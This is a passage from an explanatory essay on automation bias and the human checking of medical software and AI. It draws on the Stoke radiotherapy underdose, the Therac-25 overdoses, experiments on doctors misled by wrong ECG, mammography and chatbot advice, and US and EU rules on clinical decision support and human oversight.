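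The editorial is wrong to attribute the fall in the Polish study especially to less experienced doctors. All the doctors in that study were experienced, and Budzyń and colleagues named the lack of less experienced ones as a limitation. Experience therefore can't explain why the two studies disagree. Differences in the studies' length, patients and work pressure are more likely explanations.

### Trainees who never acquire the skill

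Neither study included beginners, who have no established skill to lose. Suppose one group of trainees learns colonoscopy with AI always on, and by the end of training finds adenomas in 30 of every 100 patients with AI but only 20 without it. A second group learns without AI and finds them in 26. Everyone in the first group has improved since the first day of training, so the group's shortfall of six patients in 100 appears only when it is compared with the second group and both work without AI.

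Levartovsky and Kopylov warned that doctors who use AI may wait for the system's marks instead of searching the bowel systematically, so a trainee might never learn to search as the best doctors do. They wanted training programmes to include sessions with the AI off, formal tests of competence and separate teaching on serrated lesions. They also called for studies that follow young doctors over time. When another correspondent, Kyle Lam, raised the effect on less experienced doctors, Budzyń and his co-authors replied that the evidence, including their own, was scarce.

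Van de Sande and colleagues recommended similar practice for qualified doctors, and wanted hospitals to record performance with and without AI separately. A hospital that looks only at the combined rate can't tell whether its doctors are getting worse while the machine makes up the difference.

Doctors who practise without AI may miss adenomas that it would have helped them find. If the rates in the trials Zhou cites applied everywhere, this would happen to about eight people in every 100 unaided examinations. But Budzyń and colleagues noted in their reply that many observational studies have found no benefit from AI in ordinary use. At Zhou's own hospital, detection was 40.1 per cent with AI and 41.8 per cent without. Van de Sande and colleagues allowed for practice on simulated cases as well as real ones. Simulation would let trainees practise the search without risk to anyone, but a skill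 learned on recordings may not carry over fully to a live patient.

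## Whether machine errors were noticed: accidents and experiments

A doctor who can still work without the machine has a better chance of catching its mistakes, but may still miss them. In one radiotherapy accident of the 1980s, a hospital in Staffordshire gave about a thousand patients too little radiation over nine years, and nobody suspected it. In another, in North America, a treatment machine called the Therac-25 burned six patients. Most of them felt it at once, but the maker told two of the hospitals that the machine could not have given an overdose.

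### A correction made twice

Radiation from a treatment machine weakens roughly with the square of the distance from the source. At the North Staffordshire Royal Infirmary in Stoke-on-Trent, staff treated some patients by the isocentric technique, in which the machine rotates around the body. The standard distance is then the distance to the tumour at the centre of the rotation. This puts the skin closer to the source than usual, so someone has to shorten the exposure.

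In 1982 the hospital began planning treatments by computer. According to *Lessons Learned from Accidental Exposures in Radiotherapy* (2000), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, staff kept making the distance correction by hand, although the program already included it. The Independent's *Physicist in cancer error is reinstated* (1992) instead places the unnecessary correction in the computer's programming. In both accounts, patients' doses were corrected twice.

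Suppose the standard distance is 100 cm and the tumour lies 10 cm deep, so the skin is 90 cm from the source. The correction is then roughly 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The computer correctly multiplies the exposure by 0.81, but a member of staff then multiplies it by 0.81 again, so the patient gets 19 per cent too little radiation. With a tumour 5 cm deep the shortfall would be about 10 per cent, and at 18 cm it would be 33 per cent. This simplified example gives a range similar to that of the real error, and it suggests that patients with the deepest tumours had the largest shortfalls.

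The Independent reported in September 1992 that the error had affected 989 patients, some of whom received 30 per cent less than the prescribed dose. A year later two radiation specialists, Thelma Bates and David Ash, finished reviewing every case. They found that the error had affected 1,045 patients and that doses were up to 35 per cent too low, according to *Computer Error Blamed for Cancer Deaths* (1993), an Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times. The later figures are more reliable because they come from the full review.

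Checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the mistake, because each correction was right on its own. A colleague who repeated the hospital's procedure would have got the same wrong dose. A diagnostic program has a similar fault if it counts one finding twice under two names.

The hospital's principal radiotherapy physicist did not realise that the computer already allowed for the distance, so she thought she still had to correct for it. The doctors probably assumed that the physicists had the dose right. The British professional report *Towards Safer Radiotherapy* notes that radiotherapy needs many different groups of staff. A doctor who prescribes a dose doesn't normally recalculate the exposure.

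The patients' symptoms didn't reveal the error either. Too little radiation doesn't cause burns, and when a tumour grows back, the obvious explanation is that the cancer resisted treatment. The error affected about two patients a week. To see a pattern, a doctor would have had to compare recurrences after isocentric treatment with recurrences after other techniques, and the two groups probably had different cancers.

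The physicist who had made the mistake discovered it herself in December 1991. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the hospital had installed a new planning system, and its results disagreed with the old one's. The public learned of the error in February 1992, when two of the hospital's cancer specialists wrote to the surviving patients. A lawyer for patients' families complained that the official inquiry had paid too little attention to the nine-year delay and to how the error was found.

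In their full review, Bates and Ash judged that the error might have harmed 492 patients, of whom 401 had died and the other 91 had seen their cancer return. They could not establish how many people the error had killed, because some of these cancers would have come back even after the correct dose, and they could not be sure how many.

According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the program calculated correctly and people misused the result, so an engineer who tested only the program would have found no fault. Newspapers blamed the computer. The Independent's *pounds 2m for victims of cancer blunder*, which reported a later settlement, said the computer had "miscalculated" the doses.

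A miscalibrated radiotherapy unit at Exeter gave 207 patients doses that were 25 per cent too high between February and July 1988, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament. *Radiation dose error undetected for 10 years* (1992), an article in the *British Medical Journal*, reports that many radiotherapists then wondered whether patients somewhere might be getting too little radiation. By then, patients in Stoke had been underdosed for six years.

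The overdose lasted five months and the underdose nine years. Staff might have noticed the overdose sooner because excess radiation produces visible reactions, though two accidents can't prove this. The mistake at Exeter was in calibration, not in a planning program, so people could also give hundreds of patients the wrong dose through their own errors.

### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) installed eleven Therac-25 radiation therapy machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files. The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger at a target, and the X-rays then passed through a filter that evened them out and absorbed much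 of their energy. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into place. If the strong beam came on with the wrong equipment in front of it, the patient could get many times the intended dose.

AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. The Therac-25 relied mainly on software, which one programmer had written over several years, partly from older code. AECL left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without any justification.

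| Date | Place | First explanation |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | The technician told the patient that the machine could not have burned her |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | AECL suspected a faulty switch |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | AECL ruled out the machine; the hospital settled on "cause unknown" |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | AECL's engineers suggested an electrical problem |
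| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | The hospital's physicist reproduced a software fault |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | AECL found a second software fault |

In the first Tyler accident, the operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, although the patient was to have electrons. She moved the cursor up, changed the letter to "e", and returned to the bottom of the screen. Meanwhile the software was setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds, and it stopped checking for changes after the first step. Because she finished within the eight seconds, the turntable moved to the position for electrons while the beam kept its settings for X-rays. The screen showed the corrected prescription. Only fast typing could trigger the fault, and this operator had become fast through practice.

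The operator turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", with a notice that treatment had paused. The display also indicated that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units of radiation she had requested. This reading was low because the beam had overwhelmed the sensors. She pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did after a pause, and the beam struck the patient again as he got up to find help. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken. Later simulations indicated that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. He died five months after the accident.

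Carelessness doesn't explain why she carried on. At another clinic, the machine reported as many as 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and the operator's manual did not explain the malfunction codes. One operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to the malfunctions. She said her instructors had told her there were "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

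The hospitals' physicists relied on AECL. After the Hamilton accident, the company had changed the switches that sensed the turntable's position and told users that this made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. But AECL had never reproduced the switch fault, and it admitted to the regulator that it could only suspect one. When a patient at Yakima developed striped burns three months after the change, staff did not believe the machine could be responsible. They looked for other causes, and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes.

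AECL in turn took the absence of known accidents as evidence of safety. It told Yakima in February 1986 that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it had investigated one at Hamilton the previous summer. The physicist at Tyler said he got the same answer in March. American law did not then require hospitals to report injuries, so regulators depended on manufacturers to do so, and each hospital thought its own case was unique.

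Tim Still, a physicist at the Marietta hospital, had raised the right question at the start when he asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam. AECL's engineers called back three days later and said it could not.

After the first accident, AECL's engineers spent a day testing the Tyler machine but could not produce Malfunction 54, because they did not know that it depended on fast typing. That partly excuses them, but the tests only justified saying that the cause was unknown, and AECL's engineer reportedly said that an overdose was impossible.

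The second Tyler patient was burned on the face three weeks later and died within a month. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, took the machine out of service and went through the treatment with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, until they got the error message to appear. Hager practised until he could type fast enough to produce it at will, and then measured the dose. His instrument read 804 rads, but he realised that the beam had overwhelmed it, as it had the machine's own sensors. After he adjusted his equipment, it measured over 4,000 rads. AECL could not reproduce the fault until he explained that the entries had to be typed quickly, and it then measured 25,000 rads.

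An even rarer fault caused the last accident. While the machine was being set up, the software repeatedly added 1 to a counter, and it checked the turntable whenever the counter was not zero. The counter could not go higher than 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. At Yakima in January 1987, the operator gave the "set" command at exactly that moment. The beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, and a patient who should have had 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000. Investigators could not reproduce the malfunction, and AECL spent a week checking the hardware before it examined the software and found the fault.

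The editing fault that injured the Tyler patients was also in the older Therac-20. At a radiotherapy school in Chicago, that machine blew fuses up to three times a week whenever a new class of students started, then ran normally for months. After hearing about Tyler, the school's physicist found that the students' unusual ways of editing the screen were setting off the fault. Nobody there had understood it for years, but it was only a nuisance because the Therac-20's separate circuits had kept the beam from coming on.

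### Why accidents can't give a rate

The accident rate of the Therac-25 should be measured per treatment, not per machine. There were six accidents among eleven machines, but the Tyler clinic alone treated more than 500 patients before its first accident. Calculating the rate would require the number of treatments at all eleven sites and the number of overdoses, including any too small to cause burns. The first Yakima patient had a milder injury than the others, and staff connected it with the machine only after a second patient was hurt there a year later.

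Official reports did not give a reliable count either. Leveson and Turner cite a US General Accounting Office study which found that the regulator learned of fewer than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that even the Therac-25 was never officially investigated, so parts of its history are still missing.

These accidents are also known only because someone eventually explained them. If Stoke had not replaced its planning system, its underdoses might have gone on for longer, and a hospital that replaced its staff and its computer together might never have discovered such an error. The two cases show how a mistake can last for months or years, but not whether that was common.

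### Failures that users could see

The failure of the records project at Massachusetts General Hospital was obvious without an investigation, because the system was off for hours at a time. Octo Barnett later wrote, in a passage that Greene and Lea quote, that its programs worked only for days or weeks, alongside the usual methods and with his own research staff operating them. The hospital gave up the project. Its partner, the computer firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, considered the demonstration of its network a success, and the demonstration helped the firm win the contract for ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

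A breakdown like this wastes money and can delay treatment, but a doctor facing a blank screen knows he has to find the information somewhere else. If the record appears as usual and only a drug allergy is missing, he doesn't know that. Hospitals were therefore likely to abandon systems that often broke down, while continuing to use some that made errors nobody noticed.

Every user of MEDLARS, an index for searching the medical literature, could tell that it was slow. It was supposed to answer a request within two days, but by the mid-1960s the average was two weeks. F. W. Lancaster's evaluation measured two less obvious faults. The searches missed 42 per cent of the relevant papers, and half of the papers they retrieved were irrelevant.

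Suppose there are 100 relevant papers on a drug. A search with these figures returns 116 papers, of which 58 are relevant and 58 are not. The doctor can discard the irrelevant papers, but he cannot see the 42 relevant ones that the search missed, and he may even think the search was thorough because the list is long.

Checking such a search doesn't require repeating all of it, which partly answers Lancaster's worry about judging the computer's work. A librarian can collect some relevant papers another way, perhaps from a specialist's files, and count how many the search retrieved. This works as long as the specialist's files don't have the same gaps as the index.

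Spot checks are good at finding a constant fault but poor at finding a rare one. One measurement of the dose actually delivered in an isocentric treatment could have shown staff at Stoke that it was too low. But if one answer in 1,000 is wrong, someone who checks 100 at random will miss the problem about nine times in ten. AECL told its customers that the Therac-25's software had been tested for 2,700 hours. When questioned, it said this meant 2,700 hours of use, which would have been little help in finding a fault that took eight seconds of fast typing to trigger.

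### Wrong readings of the electrocardiogram

Experiments, unlike accidents, can show how often people miss a machine's errors, because the researcher knows which of its answers are wrong and can count how many people accept them. Computer readings of ECGs suit such tests well because the printout puts the computer's diagnosis beside the tracing, which the doctor can use to check it.

In *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error* (2003), Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti gave ECGs to 30 internal medicine residents, sometimes with the computer's interpretation and sometimes without. Cardiologists had already decided what each tracing showed.

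| Computer's reading | Residents correct without seeing it | Residents correct when they saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 53.1% | 68.1% |
| Wrong | 56.7% | 48.3% |

Correct computer readings improved the residents' accuracy by 15 percentage points, while wrong ones lowered it by about eight, though the fall could have been due to chance. Residents made the same mistake as the computer 35 per cent of the time when they had not seen its reading and 68 per cent of the time when they had, which is stronger evidence that wrong readings misled them.

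Across all the findings, the computer still raised accuracy by six or seven points. If the gains and losses in the table held generally, a resident would do better with the printout as long as it was wrong less than about 64 per cent of the time. This supports the hope that machines would reduce mistakes on balance. But the calculation gives every finding equal weight, and one false diagnosis of a heart attack could do more harm than several correct readings of a minor abnormality could prevent.

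Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, also asked what doctors would do next. At teaching conferences, they described a patient to 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine and gave them an ECG to interpret. Some residents' ECGs included a wrong computer reading. This had no effect on how the residents interpreted the tracing, but 30 per cent of those who had seen the wrong reading recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10 per cent of those who had not.

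The difference remained among residents who agreed about the tracing. Of those who thought it showed ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, 54 per cent recommended the procedure if they had seen the computer's reading and 25 per cent if they had not. Perhaps the printout made them more certain of what they already believed. A study that recorded only doctors' diagnoses would miss this effect. The result depends on a single ECG, and another tracing might have produced a smaller difference or none.

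### Planted errors in newer programs

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested whether experience protects doctors from being misled by wrong advice. They asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays using what they were told was an AI system, which gave the wrong grade for some of the films. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80 per cent of films correctly when the advice was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Experience helped considerably when the advice was wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists then graded only 46 per cent of films correctly, compared with 82 per cent when it was right. The radiologists did not grade the same films without advice, so some of the drop may have occurred because the films with wrong advice were harder to grade.

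One might expect AI training to help too, much as Ledley and Lusted thought that doctors should understand the methods behind a machine's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken 20 hours of training that included how to judge a chatbot's answers critically. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases.

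Doctors given sound advice scored 85 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73 per cent. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases without errors, it must have scored about 62 per cent on the other three. The training did not stop these doctors from accepting errors, but it may have reduced the number they accepted. The trial can't show whether it did, because every doctor had taken the training. There was also no group without AI, so the trial can't show whether the flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice would have.

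The trial tested the doctors, using errors the researchers wrote themselves, so it matters less that the model used is no longer a leading one and that newer programs make fewer mistakes of many kinds. Users of a more accurate program would have fewer errors to catch, but also less practice in catching them.

### Habits and ordinary practice

Volunteers in an experiment make a few judgments over an hour or two, with no patient waiting. They may look harder for mistakes because they suspect a test, or take less trouble because nobody can be hurt. They also meet errors far more often than they would at work, where hundreds of correct answers may come before a wrong one. The Therac-25 operator at Tyler had learned over two years to treat a pause as harmless, which no short trial could have taught her.

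*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, a study of primary care in one region of Sweden, reviewed the past records of 988 patients whose ECG software had diagnosed one of these two heart rhythm disorders. The diagnosis was wrong for 89 of them, or 9 per cent. Doctors failed to correct it in 36 cases, and 12 patients were given unnecessary drugs to prevent blood clots.

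On these figures, doctors let through about 40 per cent of the computer's false diagnoses, which harmed or endangered roughly one in 80 of the patients the software had labelled. The accident histories contain no such rate. The study relied on doctors' written records and covered only one brand of software. It included only patients whom the computer had diagnosed, so it could not count anyone whose disturbance the computer had missed.

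Missed diagnoses can be more frequent. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* describes a study of 200 ECGs recorded before patients reached hospital, half of them from people having a serious type of heart attack. The computer missed 42 of the 100 heart attacks and raised no false alarms. In the missed cases, it most often reported that poor data quality prevented an interpretation or that the ECG was abnormal but unconfirmed. A paramedic who read either message would have had good reason to look at the tracing himself, so these misses were less dangerous than a printout calling the heart normal.

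People can also fail to notice when the machine is right. Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver (2012), in *Clinically missed cancer*, tested a program that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. It helped radiologists make fewer errors, but they ignored more than two-thirds of its prompts. Such programs often also mark healthy tissue, and a radiologist who has dismissed a hundred false marks may dismiss the next mark without much thought, as Therac-25 operators came to do with malfunction messages.

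## Who was to answer for a machine's mistake, then and now

If a doctor accepts a computer's wrong output and it harms a patient, the patient will want to know who should have caught the error. Doctors were discussing this long before the accidents of the 1980s. Vallbona, a Houston physician, wrote about the moral implications of automation in 1961, and a few years later reviewed the social and legal ones in *Social and Legal Problems of Automation in Medicine*. The usual answer was that the physician remained responsible, because the computer only advised him. That is fair only if he is free to reject the advice and can tell when he should.

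### Freedom and responsibility

François Grémy, who had worked in mathematics, physics, medicine and biostatistics, spoke about the doctor's freedom at a 1985 conference in Prague on computer-aided medical decisions. *Ethics in the History of Medical Informatics for Decision-Making* (Kulikowski, 2022) recounts that he started from the meeting of one patient and one doctor, both free to choose. He thought outside pressures could take this freedom away, and he called the extreme form of each a "terrorism". Hospitals or governments could impose economic constraints, religious and other thinkers could impose their philosophy, and statisticians and decision analysts, Grémy's own profession, could use their methods to judge doctors' actions too severely. He also thought people could exaggerate individual liberty until patient and doctor could no longer cooperate.

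If a hospital makes doctors justify in writing each departure from a program's advice, they will be tempted on a busy day to follow the program to avoid the paperwork. They have less freedom than before, but they still sign every decision and the law still holds them responsible. Some of the Stanford doctors who expected computers to bring more government control may have had something like this in mind.

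Grémy wanted patients to demand information and take as active a part as possible in decisions about their health. He thought that doctors who used a patient's case for research owed that patient careful follow-up, which would also help the doctors find wrong diagnoses.

He concluded that computer methods could clarify the alternatives but "do not make the decision", which depends on values outside the competence of the methods' designers. This is a good account of who ought to decide, but it is less convincing as a description of what happens, since a wrong printout influenced the treatment residents recommended in Southern and Arnsten's ECG experiment.

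### A careless doctor or a defective program

In *Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Computer Programs* (1985), Miller, Schaffner and Meisel asked when it was appropriate to use a medical program, who should use it, and what legal status it had if it gave medical advice. Randolph Miller was a physician who helped develop INTERNIST, and his co-authors were a philosopher and a lawyer.

A diagnostic program's legal status matters because the law has two main ways of dealing with injuries caused by its mistakes. To prove negligence, a patient must show that someone took less care than a competent person would have. Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product may have to pay even if it was careful. Courts generally apply negligence to services, such as a doctor's opinion, and product liability to goods, such as a scalpel. A diagnostic program resembles both, since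 a hospital buys it as equipment but uses it for medical advice.

Suppose a program leaves a treatable disease off its list, the doctor doesn't think of it either, and the patient dies. If a competent doctor would have thought of the disease, this doctor was negligent whatever the program printed. If most competent doctors would have missed it too, he probably wasn't, and the family must turn to the program's maker. If the court treats the program as a service, the family must prove that the programmers were careless, which is hard if they followed the best textbooks. If the court treats it as a product, the family must still show that the omission was a defect, although every such program omits some diseases. There could therefore be nobody to hold liable when the disease is rare, which is when the doctor most needs help.

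Almost thirty years later, Miller returned to the user's duties in *Ethics in Biomedical and Health Informatics* (Goodman, Cushman and Miller, 2014), which argued that software should not be allowed to overrule a human decision and that the practitioners who use it should have clinical qualifications. A qualified user is more likely to notice that a program for older children's hearts doesn't suit a newborn. But requiring qualifications would also keep such programs from people like the Navy corpsman, who needed them most.

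Doctors could also be held liable for not using a computer. Hafner, Filipowicz and Whitely (1989), in *Computers in medicine*, argued that once information systems became common, failure to use them might count as a breach of professional custom. Failure to use even an uncommon technology might create liability if it was available to the physician and would have reduced the risk to the patient. A doctor could then face a claim for following a wrong output or for ignoring a right one. If he disagreed with the program, he might consider which decision would be easier to defend in court, and that could well be the program's, because he would have a printout to support it.

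The law is still unsettled. Prunoiu, Juverdeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence*, reviewed cancer care and found no specific and uniform legislation for dividing liability among the parties. They think liability should depend on how independently the software acts. If a robot operated by itself and a software fault caused an injury, the developer would probably be responsible. If the software only supported a decision, the doctor who approved it would bear the risk, even if the doctor's liability was "indirect". Developers therefore have a reason to ask a doctor to approve every output, whether or not the doctor can judge it.

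### Testing a program before doctors rely on it

The doctor would have less to catch if someone had found the program's faults beforehand. In 1979 Peter Szolovits, a computer scientist at MIT, and Stephen Pauker, a physician in Boston, pointed out that no generally accepted criteria existed for showing that a program was safe and effective. They proposed that it should pass through several stages, each of which had to show that the next was safe enough to attempt:

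1. The developers try the program on typical cases.
2. A second program searches the first for inconsistencies.
3. The developers compare its performance on past cases with that of doctors working without it.
4. They run it on new patients, while experienced clinicians read every suggestion to make sure that it contains no gross error.
5. They run a controlled trial, in which expert judges do not know which advice came from the computer, and finally measure the effect on patients' health.

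Szolovits and Pauker compared the early stages to testing a new drug on animals. The cases would accumulate into a permanent panel, and each new version of the program would have to solve every case that any earlier version had solved. This was a sensible precaution at a time when adding a rule to an expert system could interfere with existing rules.

INTERNIST reached the third stage with its 19 published cases. The Leeds program went much further. It was one of the few programs whose effect on patients anyone measured, though without the controlled comparison that Szolovits and Pauker wanted.

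A panel of cases is weak protection against rare faults. If a fault affects one patient in 1,000 and the panel contains 300 ordinary cases, the program will pass about three times in four. Kulikowski also lists several assumptions behind the scheme, including that disease definitions stay the same over time and that the sample represents patients in other practices. Those assumptions had already failed for some early programs. Testing only the program would not have prevented the underdoses at Stoke either.

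Szolovits and Pauker considered specialists the easiest audience for the program, because they would recognise an anomalous result and ignore it. Nurses, paramedics and patients lacked this protection, so the system would need another way to detect its own errors. Szolovits and Pauker were right that users differ, but they were too confident about specialists. A specialist will reject an absurd suggestion but may well accept a plausible one, such as INTERNIST's explanation of a patient's low potassium.

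### The 1987 draft policy

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to decide which programs to examine before they went on sale. The legal definition of a medical device covered any "contrivance" for diagnosing or treating disease, which included a great deal of software. At a public workshop summarised by the FDA (1996), agency official Harvey Rudolph said that applying every device rule to all of this software would be a tremendous burden on the agency and on medicine.

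On 25 September 1987 the FDA announced a "Draft Policy Guidance for Regulation of Computer Products". According to a later FDA notice (1996), the guidance was meant to tell developers which software the agency regulated as a medical device. A general policy statement followed in 1989 and became known as the Draft Software Policy (FDA, *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications*, 2019).

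The approach exempted programs that, like a library, stored and retrieved the kind of information found in textbooks and journals, as well as programs whose output passed through "competent human intervention before any impact on human health occurs". Thorogood, Touré and colleagues (2018), in *Genetic database software as medical devices*, quote this wording and connect it with the exemption in current US law.

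A program that prints a list of diseases can't hurt anyone until a person acts on the list, whereas the Therac-25 delivered radiation directly, so an agency with a limited staff could reasonably start with machines that nobody checked. But in January 1996 Rudolph told the workshop that the agency still had no software policy, although it had had a draft "for several years".

### Whether the doctor could intervene

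An exemption based on human intervention works only if the person can recognise a mistake and has time to look for one. FDA officials seem to have had doubts about this. Mark Massi of the FDA told the workshop that the agency would worry less about an ECG program's accuracy if it used traditional measurements and an appropriate physician also read the tracing. But general clinicians used these machines too, so his division routinely asked for performance statistics on every interpretation a program could give. He also worried that newer signal-processing methods might be unreliable in ways the user could not verify.

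Rudolph listed criteria for deciding how much risk a program posed, including how serious the disease was, how soon someone had to use the information, whether the program followed accepted practice, and how clear its algorithm was. These criteria are more useful than asking only whether a human is present, because several of them affect that person's chance of catching an error. For example, someone who has only a minute to consider a drug recommendation can't look it up.

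A doctor can run out of time to check a machine's recommendations even when no single decision is urgent. If he receives 200 a day and needs two minutes to check each one, checking will take six hours and 40 minutes. Prunoiu and colleagues report that IBM's Watson for Oncology produced a recommendation in 40 seconds, whereas a board of cancer specialists needs 12 to 20 minutes. The program saves hardly any time if the doctor goes through the evidence as thoroughly as the board, and he cannot do that if he approves the recommendation in a minute. He also could not safely assume that the program was right, because its recommendations agreed with the doctors' in 89 per cent of breast cancer cases but only 58 per cent of stomach cancer cases.

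Human checking removes some errors, and a regulator could estimate how many. Suppose a program is wrong in five of every 100 cases and doctors catch 60 per cent of its errors, roughly the proportion of false ECG diagnoses that Swedish doctors caught. Two errors in every 100 cases would remain. That might be an excellent result if doctors working alone made ten equally serious errors in the same number of cases, but a poor one if they made only one. An exemption that takes the human check for granted leaves no reason to make this comparison.

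The first two computer systems that the FDA approved for examining cervical smears, in 1995, re-examined only slides that a person had already judged normal. If the machine missed an abnormal slide, the woman was no worse off than she would have been without it, as long as the first reader had been just as careful. But that reader might be less careful, knowing that a machine would check the slides again.

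David Zahniser, who worked for the cytology company Cytyc, said at the workshop that people pay more attention when they know they are in a trial, and that too many abnormal slides can also change how alert they are. He wanted trials with two groups, one using the machine and one not, so that both would be equally vigilant. He also thought researchers should consider how the machine might raise or lower vigilance in ordinary use. His design makes the comparison of accuracy fair, but if the trial keeps everybody alert, it can't show whether they become careless afterwards. Finding that out requires continued measurement after the machine is on sale.

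### The present US exemption

Congress wrote an exemption for some decision-support software into law in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG. It must use a patient's medical information or other medical information to give recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the basis for those recommendations independently, and the maker must not intend the professional to rely mainly on the software.

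FDA's interpretation is in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a 2022 edition. According to *FDA changes direction in final CDS guidance*, a note by the law firm Akin Gump, the 2022 edition interpreted the exemption much more narrowly than the agency's earlier proposals had, and left unclear whether the agency would continue to leave some lower-risk products alone, such as software that suggests possible allergens. FDA can therefore move the line between exempt and regulated software without a change in the statute. Even within one product, one function might be exempt and another regulated, for example if a program suggests drugs for an infection and also reads ECGs.

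The exemption would probably have covered MYCIN, which could show a doctor the rules behind its advice. Warner's printout of diseases and probabilities would have been a harder case, because a doctor also needed the table of frequencies to review the result. Programs that mark growths during a colonoscopy don't qualify, because they analyse images.

This is stricter than asking only for a competent human being, and it matches what the Stanford doctors wanted most, a program that explained its advice. But doctors who are shown the basis for a recommendation may still miss an error in it. The doctor whose clinic had mistaken 30 cases of disease B for disease A could have looked through the whole deck of cards and agreed with every one. The legal test also concerns what the maker intends and makes possible, so exempt software does not become a regulated device because a doctor approves 50 recommendations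 without opening a single explanation.

Since the end of 2022, US law has let makers of regulated AI submit a plan for future changes, which the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and what risks they might bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again each time. The 1979 panel of cases was meant to solve the same problem, but the two approaches may lead to different decisions.

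Suppose a program finds 90 of the 100 growths in a test set, and a new version finds 92. The new version finds seven growths that the old one missed but misses five that the old one found. It would fail under Szolovits and Pauker's rule but pass under a plan based only on the total. The total is a fair measure of the benefit to patients in general. But doctors who have learned where the old version tends to fail won't expect the five new misses.

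*How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* (2026) recommends that hospitals manage such updates somewhat like their lists of approved drugs. Version changes "cannot be silent", and each needs regression testing, which means rerunning earlier test cases to see whether anything has got worse. The article also distinguishes software that drafts text for a doctor to sign from software that enters data in the record or proposes an order that others can carry out. It considers the second kind much closer to a medical device. The distinction is sensible, although a false statement in a signed letter can mislead the next doctor too.

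### The European duty of oversight

The European Union's AI Act makes oversight a duty in its own right. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

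*The EU AI Act* (2026), a guide for healthcare facilities, describes how hospitals might appoint qualified staff to supervise each high-risk system and give them the technical means to adapt it or turn it off. It recommends both a set procedure for overriding the system and screen displays that help explain its output. It also warns about confirmation bias, in which a clinician accepts the AI's answer because it matches their first impression, or dismisses it because it doesn't. A wrong answer accepted this way is especially hard to catch because the clinician and the AI seem to have reached it independently.

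The June 2026 guide calls oversight a legal obligation, but hospitals do not have to meet it yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including most medical devices that use AI.

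Until then, European hospitals and makers work mainly under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (2026) compares the two laws, using a system that sorts prostate scans as its example. The device regulation calls for safety mechanisms that could imply a way to override the system, but it does not specifically require human oversight. In the example, the system sends uncertain scans to a radiologist. Users should also pass a case to a radiologist, and record the reason, if the image is poor or the output looks inconsistent with the scan.

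This works well for cases that somebody recognises as doubtful. A scan that the system confidently classifies as normal, and that looks normal to a hurried user, won't reach a radiologist by either route. To find such cases, a hospital would also need radiologists to read some of the confident negatives.

Awareness of automation bias may also do less than lawmakers hope. Training did not stop the doctors in Pakistan from accepting planted errors in a chatbot's advice. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) similarly concludes that oversight in general is insufficient if clinicians can't reliably detect errors, lack time to question the output, or receive too many recommendations. The AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring overseers to have authority and competence. A hospital could still assign a capable overseer more cases than anyone could check, even if she had the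 power to switch the system off.

### Early worries and present safeguards

The table covers five worries from the early debate. The last column shows whether present rules require anyone to measure the problem itself, since a hospital can train its staff, file the certificates and still not know how many errors those staff miss. The AI Act duties in the table do not yet apply to high-risk systems.

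| Early worry | Early safeguard | Present safeguard | Do present rules require measurement? |
|---|---|---|---|
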